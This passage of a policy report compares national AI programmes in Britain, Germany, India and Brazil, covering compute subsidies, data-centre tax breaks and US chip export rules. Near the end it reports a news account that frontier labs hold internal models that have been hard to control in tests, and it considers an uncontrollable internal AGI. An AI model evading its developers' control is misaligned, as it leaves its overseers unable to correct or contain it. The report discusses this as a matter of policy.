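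The sum was misleading. German newspapers later reported that only about €110 million of it was an investment in shares, and that most of the rest was research funding and expected orders. Even the full amount was a small fraction of what OpenAI was about to spend. In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build the largest models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company turned to software that helps ministries and manufacturers use AI models, including those of other developers. The model it released that summer was small, with 7 billion parameters.

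Lack of money is a more likely explanation for Aleph Alpha's change of course than lack of talent or regulation, because Germany has plenty of AI researchers and the company changed course before the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied. Customers could buy better models from American companies that were spending many times as much, and these sales gave those companies more revenue to spend on the next model. Mistral in France had more capital and kept going longer, so the same outcome was not inevitable for every European company.

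### Public machines beside private ones

The table compares the largest public machine in each country with the largest private site that has a usable figure. Chip counts for the British and German machines come from their operators and owners. Each Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene.

| Country | Public machine | H100-equivalents | Private data centre | H100-equivalents |
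|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | El Capitan | About 44,000 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |
| Germany | JUPITER | About 24,000 | Deutsche Telekom, Munich | At most about 25,000 |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | Microsoft and Nscale, Loughton (planned for 2027) | About 58,000 |

The El Capitan supercomputer, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, is about as fast in low-precision arithmetic and is open to outside scientists. The hyperscalers don't publish how many chips they keep in London or Frankfurt, so the largest private holdings in Britain or Germany may be bigger than the known figures. Epoch AI looks for smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its coverage, but most of the large data centres it finds are still in America.

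Colossus 2 has more than 30 times the computing power of El Capitan in the United States, about 60 times that of JUPITER in Germany and about 270 times that of Isambard-AI in the United Kingdom. The three public machines are much closer to one another, and Germany would be a serious competitor if only governments built such machines. El Capitan has less than twice the computing power of JUPITER, although the American economy is six times larger than Germany's.

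The rich countries differ mainly in private computing capacity. Telekom's cloud in Munich is no larger than the public supercomputer JUPITER, whereas the largest private site in the United States is far larger than any the American government owns. Britain's planned site at Loughton would be larger than any of the three public machines, but it is being built for Microsoft.

Training a leading model also takes much less computing power than Colossus 2 has, so the cluster used to train GPT-6 Astra is a fairer comparison. JUPITER has about a tenth of that cluster's computing power and Isambard-AI about a fiftieth. Either could in principle do the same training by running for much longer, but its operator would have to turn away all other users for years. A European gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwell chips would be about the right size to train GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI trained that model before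 any such gigafactory had been built.

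## National AI programmes in India and Brazil

India pays part of the rent when researchers, start-ups and public bodies use chips that private companies own, whereas Britain and Germany bought supercomputers for their researchers. Brazil runs a public supercomputer, but its AI plan consists largely of loans to companies, and its newest measure is a tax break for data centres. Both approaches cost a government less at the start than buying large machines, and they leave more decisions to the companies that own the chips.

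### India's unspent budget

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, about $1.1 billion at 2026 exchange rates. The mission aims to make compute affordable, produce Indian models for Indian languages and reduce reliance on foreign technology. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, compute gets 44% of the money, foundation models and start-up finance about 19% each, and work on safe and trusted AI 0.2%.

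India's AI mission has spent far less than its total budget. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), which uses budget documents, puts spending at 0.19 billion rupees for the year to March 2025. The government budgeted 20 billion for the next year, cut that to 8 billion, and set aside 10 billion for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends all of this, it will have used only 18% of its total budget in three years. The blog veda.ng, citing a parliamentary answer, reports that the agency in charge had received 4 billion rupees by February 2026.

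Spending on the programme is low partly because the state has mostly paid when somebody uses a GPU, not when a company installs one. Ministers have talked about a second mission since early 2026, but the government still reports its results under the first.

### From application to hourly price

Companies bid to supply GPUs by offering an hourly price for each type. The lowest bid sets the official price, and the other bidders can join by matching it. According to a government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament, qualified bidders offered 18,693 GPUs in the first round. They had already installed 14,461 of these, so at that stage the programme mostly provided access to existing chips.

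Further rounds brought the total above 38,000 GPUs by December 2025 and above 45,000 by June 2026, according to Financial Express. *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* reports 62,000, which may include chips still on order.

Applicants log in to the IndiaAI Compute Portal with a government digital identity and upload documents for an official to check. Under the portal's eligibility rules, a researcher may qualify with 150 citations, while a start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either 5 million rupees (about $55,000) in yearly revenue or 10 million rupees (about $110,000) in funding. These thresholds keep out frivolous applications but also very young companies.

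The applicant then submits a project proposal with a list of the services it needs and their cost. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours and sends larger ones to a committee. The committee takes applications until the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. Successful applicants have 30 days to start.

A start-up renting eight H100s for 25 days would use 4,800 GPU-hours, just below the threshold. At the lowest bid of 153 rupees an hour, the bill would be about 734,000 rupees. The state would cover 40%, and the start-up would pay the provider the remaining 440,000 or so, a little under $5,000. That is 92 rupees an hour, the rate that the government gave parliament in July 2025, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The 65 rupees quoted in official speeches is an average that includes much weaker chips.

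This price is low, but the official discounts need careful reading. A table from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, compares bids with market prices. For H100s on six-month contracts, it lists a 65% discount on one GPU and an 89% discount on a set of eight. The bid per GPU is the same in both cases. The discounts differ only because the table puts the market price at about 1,283 rupees per GPU in a set of eight, more than three times its figure for a single GPU.

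The terms for companies that train foundation models are less clear. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the state pays their entire compute bill. But veda.ng, relaying Indian press reports, puts the subsidy for the start-up Sarvam at 987 million of 2.47 billion rupees, or about 40%. Sarvam reportedly received it as debt that may convert into a government stake of 1–2%.

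### Yotta and the idle GPUs

Yotta, a data-centre company in the Hiranandani property group, was the first big Indian supplier of advanced GPUs and one of the mission's main bidders. *Yotta*, a review of its cloud service by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that the company has announced more than 16,000 working H100s and a total of 32,768 GPUs by the end of 2025. The reviewers could not test the service.

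TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited* ranks one Yotta system 32nd in the world in June 2026, with 294,336 cores. Each server of that model has 112 CPU cores and eight H100s, which the list counts as 132 cores each, so the system has 252 servers and 2,016 H100s. The list therefore confirms only an eighth of the announced H100s, though Yotta may well own other systems that it has not entered.

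Most of the mission's GPUs are idle. According to Veda.ng, which relays an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to its providers, the providers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

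Rhodium Group's October report also puts idle capacity at nearly 80%, but places more weight on weak demand. According to Financial Express's summary of the report, India's large IT firms prefer global clouds, few start-ups train their own models, and most AI products Indians use run on servers abroad. The IndiaAI letter is consistent with both explanations. Faster approval would help users who are waiting, but 62% of the GPUs would have been idle even if every assigned one had been running.

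The Indian government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours by August 2026, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a news agency report. All 45,000 GPUs could supply that many hours in nine days. The total probably leaves out the largest training projects, because Sarvam's reported allocation of 4,096 H100s for six months would alone be almost 18 million GPU-hours.

Start-ups also had fewer projects than government bodies. Of the 190 projects approved under the India AI Mission by March, government bodies had 78, start-ups and small businesses 46, and researchers 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026).

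In October the Indian government changed its terms for GPU providers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that officials will encourage providers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial prices. For a new round of 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it as people apply.

This moves the risk of idle chips from the providers to the state, and it could be expensive. Running 10,000 GPUs non-stop for five years would use 438 million GPU-hours. At 115 rupees an hour, the average lowest bid in earlier rounds, those hours would cost about 50 billion rupees, more than the mission's whole compute budget of 45.6 billion. The government would have to buy fewer hours, choose cheaper chips or recover much of the cost from users.

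### Sarvam, BharatGen and other Indian models

Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, released India's best-known models in early 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay, has about 10 billion rupees of government support. It has produced Param-1, a small model for Hindi and English, and a newer 17-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages. In November 2026 the government presented three more models, including EKA-1 from the start-up Soket AI.

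A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data:

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Active per token (billion) | Training data (trillion tokens) | Estimated training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 105 | About 10 | 12 | 7 × 10²³ |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 | About 2.4 | 16 | 2 × 10²³ |
| BharatGen Param-1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | At least 5 | About 10²³ |
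| EKA-1 | 26 | At most 26 | 7.5 | At most 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Sarvam's larger model used about a thirtieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a frontier model of 2023. That fraction excludes the later stages of Sarvam's training, which may have added a good deal. The basic training could be done in a week or two on 4,096 H100s, and Sarvam reportedly had access for six months, enough for much more than one run, so chips were probably not the only limit on the model's size.

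In Sarvam's own tests, its 105-billion-parameter model scores about 79% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. That is close to the 80% scored by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, though the leading American models had passed 90% by then. Sarvam also reports that its model won about 90% of head-to-head comparisons in Indian languages. Sarvam chose the opponents and another AI model judged the comparisons, so these results are weaker evidence than an independent test with native speakers would be.

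These models show that Indian teams can train useful systems from scratch on modest budgets, but they don't bring India close to the frontier and still depend on foreign technology. Financial Express reports that ZenteiQ trained two of the November models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, on TPUs in Google's cloud. Small models like these can run offline on a hospital's or ministry's own computers, so users have more control over them than the use of foreign chips in training might suggest.

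### Bhashini

Bhashini, the government's translation service, began in 2022, before the IndiaAI Mission. To translate spoken Tamil into Hindi, it uses one model to turn the speech into text, another to translate the text, and a third to read the translation aloud. Public agencies and companies can connect their websites and apps to it. Some of its technology comes from AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras whose IndicTrans2 (2023) was the first open translation model to cover all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The group trained it on about 230 million pairs of matching sentences.

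In 2026, Bhashini moved from a foreign company's cloud to one run by Yotta, an Indian company, so a foreign cloud provider can no longer raise the price or cut off the service. The GPUs still come from Nvidia, however, and if Yotta can't buy replacements in a few years, the service will again be at risk because it depends on a foreign supplier.

### Foreign data centres in India

Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for India by 2029, Amazon more than $35 billion by 2030, and Google about $15 billion over five years for a data-centre hub near Visakhapatnam on the east coast. Together, these pledges total about 60 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. However, the companies may not spend the full amounts, and Amazon's pledge covers all its Indian businesses, including retail.

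The owners will decide which chips to install, what to charge and which customers to serve first. Hyperscalers lease about 60% of India's data-centre capacity, while sites used only by Indian organisations account for less than 13%, according to Rhodium findings reported by Financial Express. Indian firms have a share in some of the projects. Google's partners include the Adani group, which will supply buildings and power but won't decide what Google computes there.

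The Indian government has some influence through land, electricity and tax, and has used much of it to attract foreign firms. Angel One's *Union Budget 2026* (2026) describes a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign firms that use data centres in India to sell cloud services to customers outside the country. These firms must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, so some billing and tax revenue stays in India, but the reseller does not control the chips.

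The India Forum's *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India’s Data Centres* argues that global companies will get cheap land, power and water, and will benefit from India's low emissions per person. The harm depends on where they build, because a data centre on the coast can cool its machines with seawater, while one near a dry inland city may compete with households and farms for water.

### Carnegie's case for partial sovereignty

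*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), an essay for the foreign-policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, concludes that full AI sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries. It recommends "managed interdependence", which means that countries choose their dependencies and spread them out instead of trying to remove them.

In February 2026, the United Arab Emirates agreed to build a supercomputer in India. The Emirati state firm G42 will fund it, the American company Cerebras will supply the chips, and India will set the rules, including a requirement to store data in the country. At 8 exaflops, the machine would match between 4,000 and 8,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The AI computer that the Indian government has ordered for its own data centre in Delhi is far smaller, at about 1.1 exaflops.

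Joshi also cites a study by another American think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which found Nvidia GPUs in 52% of the AI infrastructure projects it tracked worldwide. This figure is the share of projects that use Nvidia GPUs, not the share of compute Nvidia supplies. It is good evidence of dependence on one company, but it doesn't show that another country could never replace Nvidia.

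India's chip industry supports Joshi's conclusion more directly. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects worth 1.64 trillion rupees, and three have begun commercial production. But the most advanced planned factory, Tata's in Gujarat, will make chips with 28-nanometre technology, which is several generations too old for a modern AI processor.

The Emirati deal lets India avoid relying only on Nvidia and the hyperscalers. India still depends on the United States, because Cerebras is also American, and it now needs the goodwill of the Emirati government as well. Managed interdependence works best when suppliers are real alternatives to each other, and there are still few alternative suppliers of AI chips outside the United States and China.

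### Brazil's AI plan

The Brazilian government launched its AI plan, the PBIA, in July 2024 under the title "AI for the good of all", with 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) through 2028. The largest part, 13.8 billion, is for AI in business. Infrastructure and AI development get 5.8 billion, public services 1.8 billion, training 1.2 billion and support for regulation about 0.1 billion.

Credit, mainly from public lenders, makes up about 12.7 billion reais of Brazil's plan, and the rest comes to about 10 billion. Companies have to repay the credit, so they borrow only if they see a profitable use for AI. Such loans can help a manufacturer buy software or sensors, but few lenders would finance a frontier model that might never earn back its cost.

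Brazil's spending is hard to measure because the money comes from the federal budget, a national science fund, state companies and development banks, which count it at different stages. A bank, for example, may announce a loan when it approves it, long before the borrower receives anything. In August 2026 the government announced 2.3 billion reais, a tenth of the plan, but this may not all have been paid out. India's record looks worse than Brazil's but is much easier to check.

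### Santos Dumont and its planned successor

Brazil's main public supercomputer for research is Santos Dumont, at the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing in Petrópolis, near Rio de Janeiro. Researchers from across the country can submit project proposals to use it remotely for free. A recent upgrade, with money from the state-controlled oil company Petrobras, raised its peak performance in high-precision arithmetic from about 5 petaflops to nearly 19. It now has several hundred modern GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, a small fraction of the number in Britain's Isambard-AI.

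Petrobras owns more powerful machines, which it uses to search seismic data for signs of oil and gas. As in the United States, the largest computers belong to the organisation that can profit most from using them.

The PBIA sets aside 1.8 billion reais, about $350 million, for a successor that would be among the world's five most powerful supercomputers. That goal was ambitious in 2024 and has become less realistic since. Germany's JUPITER, which now ranks fifth, has a budget of €500 million, including operation. At the cost per chip of OpenAI's Abilene site, $350 million would buy about 11,000 H100-equivalents. A machine of that size would be twice as large as Isambard-AI and would help Brazilian researchers enormously, whatever its rank.

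### Redata, the tax break for data centres

Brazil's Redata suspends federal taxes on data-centre equipment. The government created it in September 2025 by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law in time. The measure lapsed in February 2026. Congress then took up a separate bill, which the Senate passed on 1 September and the president signed on 15 September as Law 15.504, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026* (2026).

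Brazil's Redata regime suspends federal sales and industrial taxes on servers and other data centre equipment, as well as import duty on products not made in Brazil, according to Mondaq's *Tributação para datacenters ganha regime especial com o Redata*. The suspension becomes a full exemption once the company has installed the equipment and met the conditions. If the company breaks the conditions, it owes the taxes with interest and fines.

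To get Brazil's tax break for data centres, a company must use only renewable or low-emission energy, meet water targets and invest 2% of the value of the equipment in Brazilian research. It must also offer part of its capacity to Brazilian customers or spend more on innovation instead. The lower house's version of the bill set this share at 10% or more, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Brazil Lower House Approves Bill on Tax Incentive for Data Processing Centers* (2026). A company could therefore qualify while selling up to 90% of its computing power abroad.

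Redata lasts five years, but the best part of it ends much sooner. According to *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata*, a note on the bill by the law firm Machado Meyer, the relief from sales and industrial taxes ends on 31 December 2026 because of a wider tax reform. Companies therefore had three and a half months to use it after the president signed the law. Only the relief from import duty continues.

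Startupi's *Redata* (2026) reports an official estimate of 5.2 billion reais in lost revenue for 2026 and more than 7 billion over the first years. The 2026 loss will probably be smaller because the law came late. Even so, Brazil was prepared to give up more revenue for private data centres than the PBIA assigns to infrastructure and AI development.

Investors have responded, at least with plans. Veja's *Redata já impulsiona projetos de R$ 20 bi para data centers* reports plans worth 20 billion reais from four companies, only one of which it describes as Brazilian. TNOnline's *ReData deve incentivar data centers menores e próximos dos usuários finais* counts 28 large projects under construction or planned, worth about 430 billion reais (roughly $80 billion).

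### Power, water and jobs

The Senate's final text changed the energy rule from renewable sources to "renewable or low-emission" ones. BMA (2026), another law firm, notes that this leaves room for natural gas, and that the energy minister publicly supported including it. Gas plants can run when the wind drops, which matters to a data centre that runs day and night. But burning more gas would weaken one of the main arguments for building data centres in Brazil, its clean electricity.

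The bill sets a strict water limit of 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year could use up to about 44 million litres, roughly what 800 people use at home. To meet the limit, operators have to recirculate their cooling water or cool with air, which usually takes more electricity. The limit doesn't cover water used by the power plants that supply the site.

Local residents also object to how companies choose sites. MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026) reports that critics find the environmental safeguards vague and worry about the lands of Indigenous peoples and Quilombola communities, which descend from people who escaped slavery. In the north-eastern state of Ceará, the Anacé people have protested against a planned TikTok data centre, saying nobody properly consulted them.

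Supporters point to jobs. The Exame opinion article *Sem uma indústria competitiva, Brasil pode ficar de fora da corrida* (2026) cites a Getulio Vargas Foundation estimate that every million reais invested creates 7.5 direct and indirect jobs. At that rate, the 430 billion reais of planned projects would create 3.2 million jobs. This is hard to believe, because much of the money would go to foreign chipmakers and many of the remaining jobs would end with construction. The article makes the more cautious point that Brazil gains more when local firms supply transformers, cables and cooling systems.

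### Portuguese models and Latam-GPT

The Brazilian start-up Maritaca AI has mostly adapted existing models to Portuguese. In 2023, its researchers built Sabiá by further training Meta's LLaMA models and another open model on Portuguese text, using 3% or less of the originals' training compute. The largest version did about as well as GPT-3.5 on a set of 14 Portuguese datasets. This is a very efficient way to get a good local model, but it depends on developers abroad continuing to release strong open models.

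Training a model from scratch gives developers more control, but they may still depend on computers in other countries. A Brazilian researcher at the University of Bonn in Germany led the project that trained Tucano, a set of small Portuguese-language models, on the university's own cluster.

Latam-GPT is a regional project led by CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, with partners in Brazil and many other countries. Its first version, from February 2026, adapts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, using Spanish and Portuguese text that the partners collected. The project had a budget of about $550,000 and trained the model on Amazon's cloud. The partners chose the data, which gave them real influence over how the model describes the region, but Meta had already made most of the technical choices.

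### What each country had to build on

Brazil's programme is larger than India's, although India has far more people. The PBIA comes to about $19 per person, or $8 without the credit, compared with less than $1 for the IndiaAI Mission. India's size matters more to companies, which want its engineers, its future customers and the data they generate. So far, India's large population has not led to high demand for domestic compute, as the idle GPUs show.

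India has a stronger linguistic reason than Brazil to build its own models. Many Indian languages have tens of millions of speakers but little text online, so foreign developers have less data and less commercial reason to serve them well. Portuguese has over 200 million speakers and a great deal of online text, and foreign models already handle it well. Brazilian developers therefore have to compete on knowledge of local law, schools or health care, which is a less persuasive reason to build a national model.

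Brazil has an advantage over India in electricity. Close to nine-tenths of its power comes from renewable sources, mainly hydroelectric dams and wind, while coal supplies about three-quarters of India's. Wind and solar farms in Brazil's north-east sometimes have to cut their output because the grid can't carry it all, so data centres nearby could use power that now goes to waste. This makes Brazil an attractive place to run other countries' models, and Redata's terms depend little on who owns them.

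Both governments already run digital services that reach most of their people. India has the Aadhaar identity system and UPI payments, and Brazil has the gov.br login and Pix payments. An AI service can use these to identify users, take payments and reach people who would never visit a start-up's website. India has gone further in connecting AI to its digital services. Applicants for GPUs can log in with DigiLocker, the state's online document wallet, and public agencies can add Bhashini to services they already run. Few countries have as many health records as Brazil's public health system, but hospitals and cities often store them in incompatible formats, which must be reconciled before a model can learn much from the records.

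## Export rules and access to the strongest models

The national programmes in Britain, Germany, India and Brazil all run mainly on chips designed by American companies, which gives the American government some power over each of them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence and which buyers get one. Its rules also cover many chips and servers made abroad with American technology. Access to the best models depends mostly on a few companies, which choose what to release and to whom.

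### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions and limits that depended on the buyer's location. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips*, BIS argued that a worldwide requirement was the best way to manage the risks of exporting large numbers of chips and the most advanced models.

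Britain and Germany were among 18 allies whose companies could import chips more or less freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could get none. Buyers in a large middle group of countries, including India, Brazil, Israel and Singapore, faced limits on quantity.

Under this rule, an Indian data-centre company could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, according to Business Standard's *US restrictions on exports of AI chips likely to hurt India*. A larger order would have needed a licence and counted towards a national cap, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts at 50,000 GPUs. India could have doubled the cap by signing an agreement with the American government. The company could also have applied to become a "validated end user", with a separate limit that was set to rise from 100,000 H100-equivalents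 in 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

A cap of 50,000 GPUs was not far above the number India later installed. The IndiaAI Mission's suppliers alone had more than 45,000 by June 2026, though some were weaker than an H100 and some predated the rule. The cap also allowed only about a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra.

American cloud companies faced much looser limits. They could build data centres in countries in the middle group if they kept at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7% in any one other country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have put 350,000 of them in India, seven times the national cap.

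The Indian chip industry's trade association told Business Standard that the rule would give American companies an advantage over Indian ones and would start to hurt around 2027. American experts attributed India's place in the middle group to its ties with Russia and to doubts about how well it could control the technology.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Models with published weights were exempt. A customer in Brazil could still have used a closed American model over the internet, because the weights would have stayed on the company's servers. The licence requirement would have mattered mainly to companies that wanted to run such a model in a foreign data centre.

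### From rescission to the rule of November 2026

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. BIS never enforced the requirements, including the caps, but it didn't formally remove them until November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

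BIS relaxed its export policy towards China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January. Officials now consider applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming a refusal, but they still presume a refusal for stronger chips.

The replacement for the Diffusion rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly covers remote access, which means renting chips in another country over the internet. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that they know will provide companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres that already rent out significant computing power to such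 companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, but the bill never became law. WilmerHale also points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the threshold is less than half of what a buyer could import without a licence under the Diffusion rule.

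The other main part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS can add more countries to this list. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

| Country | Terms under the Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Terms since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No export licence for domestic sales | No export licence for domestic sales |
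| United Kingdom, Germany | No national cap | No general licence requirement |
| India | National cap of about 50,000 GPUs, with exceptions | No general licence requirement |
| Brazil | Same as India | Case-by-case licence, except for American-owned buyers |
| China | Barred | Case-by-case licence for the H200 and weaker chips; refusal likely for stronger ones |

British, German and Indian companies can buy Nvidia's best chips if they can afford them and Nvidia has stock. They need a licence only if the chips will serve Chinese or other embargoed customers above the threshold. In less than two years, India went from having its chip imports capped to having the same terms as Britain and Germany. A Brazilian company now needs permission that it didn't need in October.

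Small Brazilian buyers are worse off than they would have been under the Diffusion rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS has abolished the exemption for small orders. A Brazilian university's order for sixteen H100s would have been well below the old limit of 1,700, but may now need a licence.

### Why Brazil is on the list

The American government says that the five countries present a higher-than-normal risk of chips ending up in China. There is a good deal of evidence for this in Southeast Asia. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American think-tank analyst, cited a White House statement when he told the Hindustan Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. In the same interview, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, he called Brazil "the outlier" and could only suggest that its growing data-centre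 industry and weak rules on disclosing company ownership might explain why the government considers it a risk.

The American government's explanation is similar. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that it cited Brazil's fast-growing data-centre industry and the presence of Huawei's cloud business, but did not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. These facts suggest that diversion could happen, but the evidence against Thailand is much stronger.

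ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, objects that the rule puts local firms at a disadvantage. A Brazilian cloud company must apply to BIS for each covered purchase and wait, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring the same chips into the country without a licence. ABES also expects higher costs and problems for universities. Juliana Antonelli, who directs a Brazilian institute, accepts that the security concern is serious but argues in *Entre Washington e Pequim* (2026) that the rule leaves Brazil's decisions about its infrastructure dependent on a foreign power.

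The Brazilian government has responded more cautiously, stressing that the rule requires authorisation and is not a ban. It has set up a task force under two ministers to study the effects. Companies and governments can submit comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. How much harm the rule does will depend largely on how fast BIS handles applications, which is not yet known.

BIS will consider Brazil's own export controls and its cooperation with American officials when it reviews licence applications. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on other chips. The licences therefore let the American government influence Brazilian policy as well as individual sales.

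The rule could also undercut Redata, Brazil's tax break for data centres. One of the country's largest projects is the complex in Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Advanced chips for the site will need a licence to enter Brazil unless the recipient is American-owned. WilmerHale notes that this requirement applies whatever the chips are for. The separate limit on remote access exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content. That exemption could cover choosing videos for TikTok users if the supplier reports the arrangement, but it ends if ByteDance also uses those chips for generative AI.

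### The American AI Exports programme

The American government also promotes exports to countries it trusts. Through the American AI Exports programme, it helps groups of companies sell complete packages that include chips and servers, data systems, models, security and applications. Officials now call it the American SI Exports Program, because the administration has started to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

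Foreign companies can join a group unless they are located in China or under Chinese control. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* reports that the U.S. Department of Commerce generally expects at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from the United States. Selected groups may get faster reviews of export licences, priority for federal loans and help from American diplomats, according to the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the department chose the first 33 groups in November 2026, and that the software company Salesforce leads or belongs to one of them.

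Among the five countries, only Brazil's buyers need a licence, so they gain most from faster licence reviews. A Brazilian ministry might get its chips sooner by buying an American package than by ordering them for a system of its own design, but it would then depend on American suppliers for the models and applications too. Germany, India and Britain have less reason to accept that dependence.

The programme may also change less than the number of groups suggests. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A better test would be whether the programme wins contracts that would otherwise have gone to Chinese suppliers, but it is too new to be judged that way.

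### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs to AI. It first met in Washington in December 2025, and Britain took part. By June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), its members were the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, India, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Greece, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union. Of the five countries, only Brazil was not a member.

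Membership of Pax Silica has brought few firm commitments. In June, ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) described the group as based on declarations of principle. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) quoted an Emirati minister as saying that joining would speed up his country's investments in the United States. On 15 November, ten members signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology and agreed to set up working groups. India and Britain signed, but Germany did not, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

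Singapore also signed, and the next day BIS announced that chips for Singapore would need a licence. Membership doesn't guarantee access to chips, so India probably has good terms more because there is little evidence of diversion there than because it signed. Those terms could change if Chinese companies start renting large amounts of compute from Indian data centres.

### Models that nobody can buy

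When BIS removed the Diffusion rule, it also removed the control on model weights. American developers therefore have more freedom to decide which foreign customers get their models. Some of the strongest models are not on general sale. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in its index while only selected users could use it.

Companies keep other models internal. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and some are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic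 said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The report relies largely on what employees say and doesn't measure how far ahead the internal models are. But even a modest gap matters to a country that plans to buy its AI, because it is counting on companies to sell it whatever they build, at a price it can afford and without much delay. So far companies have usually done this, because they need the revenue and customers can go to a competitor.

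Competition protects buyers only while at least one leading company is willing to sell. If all the leading companies held back their best models, neither India nor Germany could get one by offering more money. The companies could still use those models for their own research and products. If the first AGI were an internal model, its early benefits would go to its developer, and perhaps to the American government, before anyone else could buy it. Buyers might still be better off waiting than deploying a system that its developer can't control, but they would have no part in that decision.

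### Open-weight models

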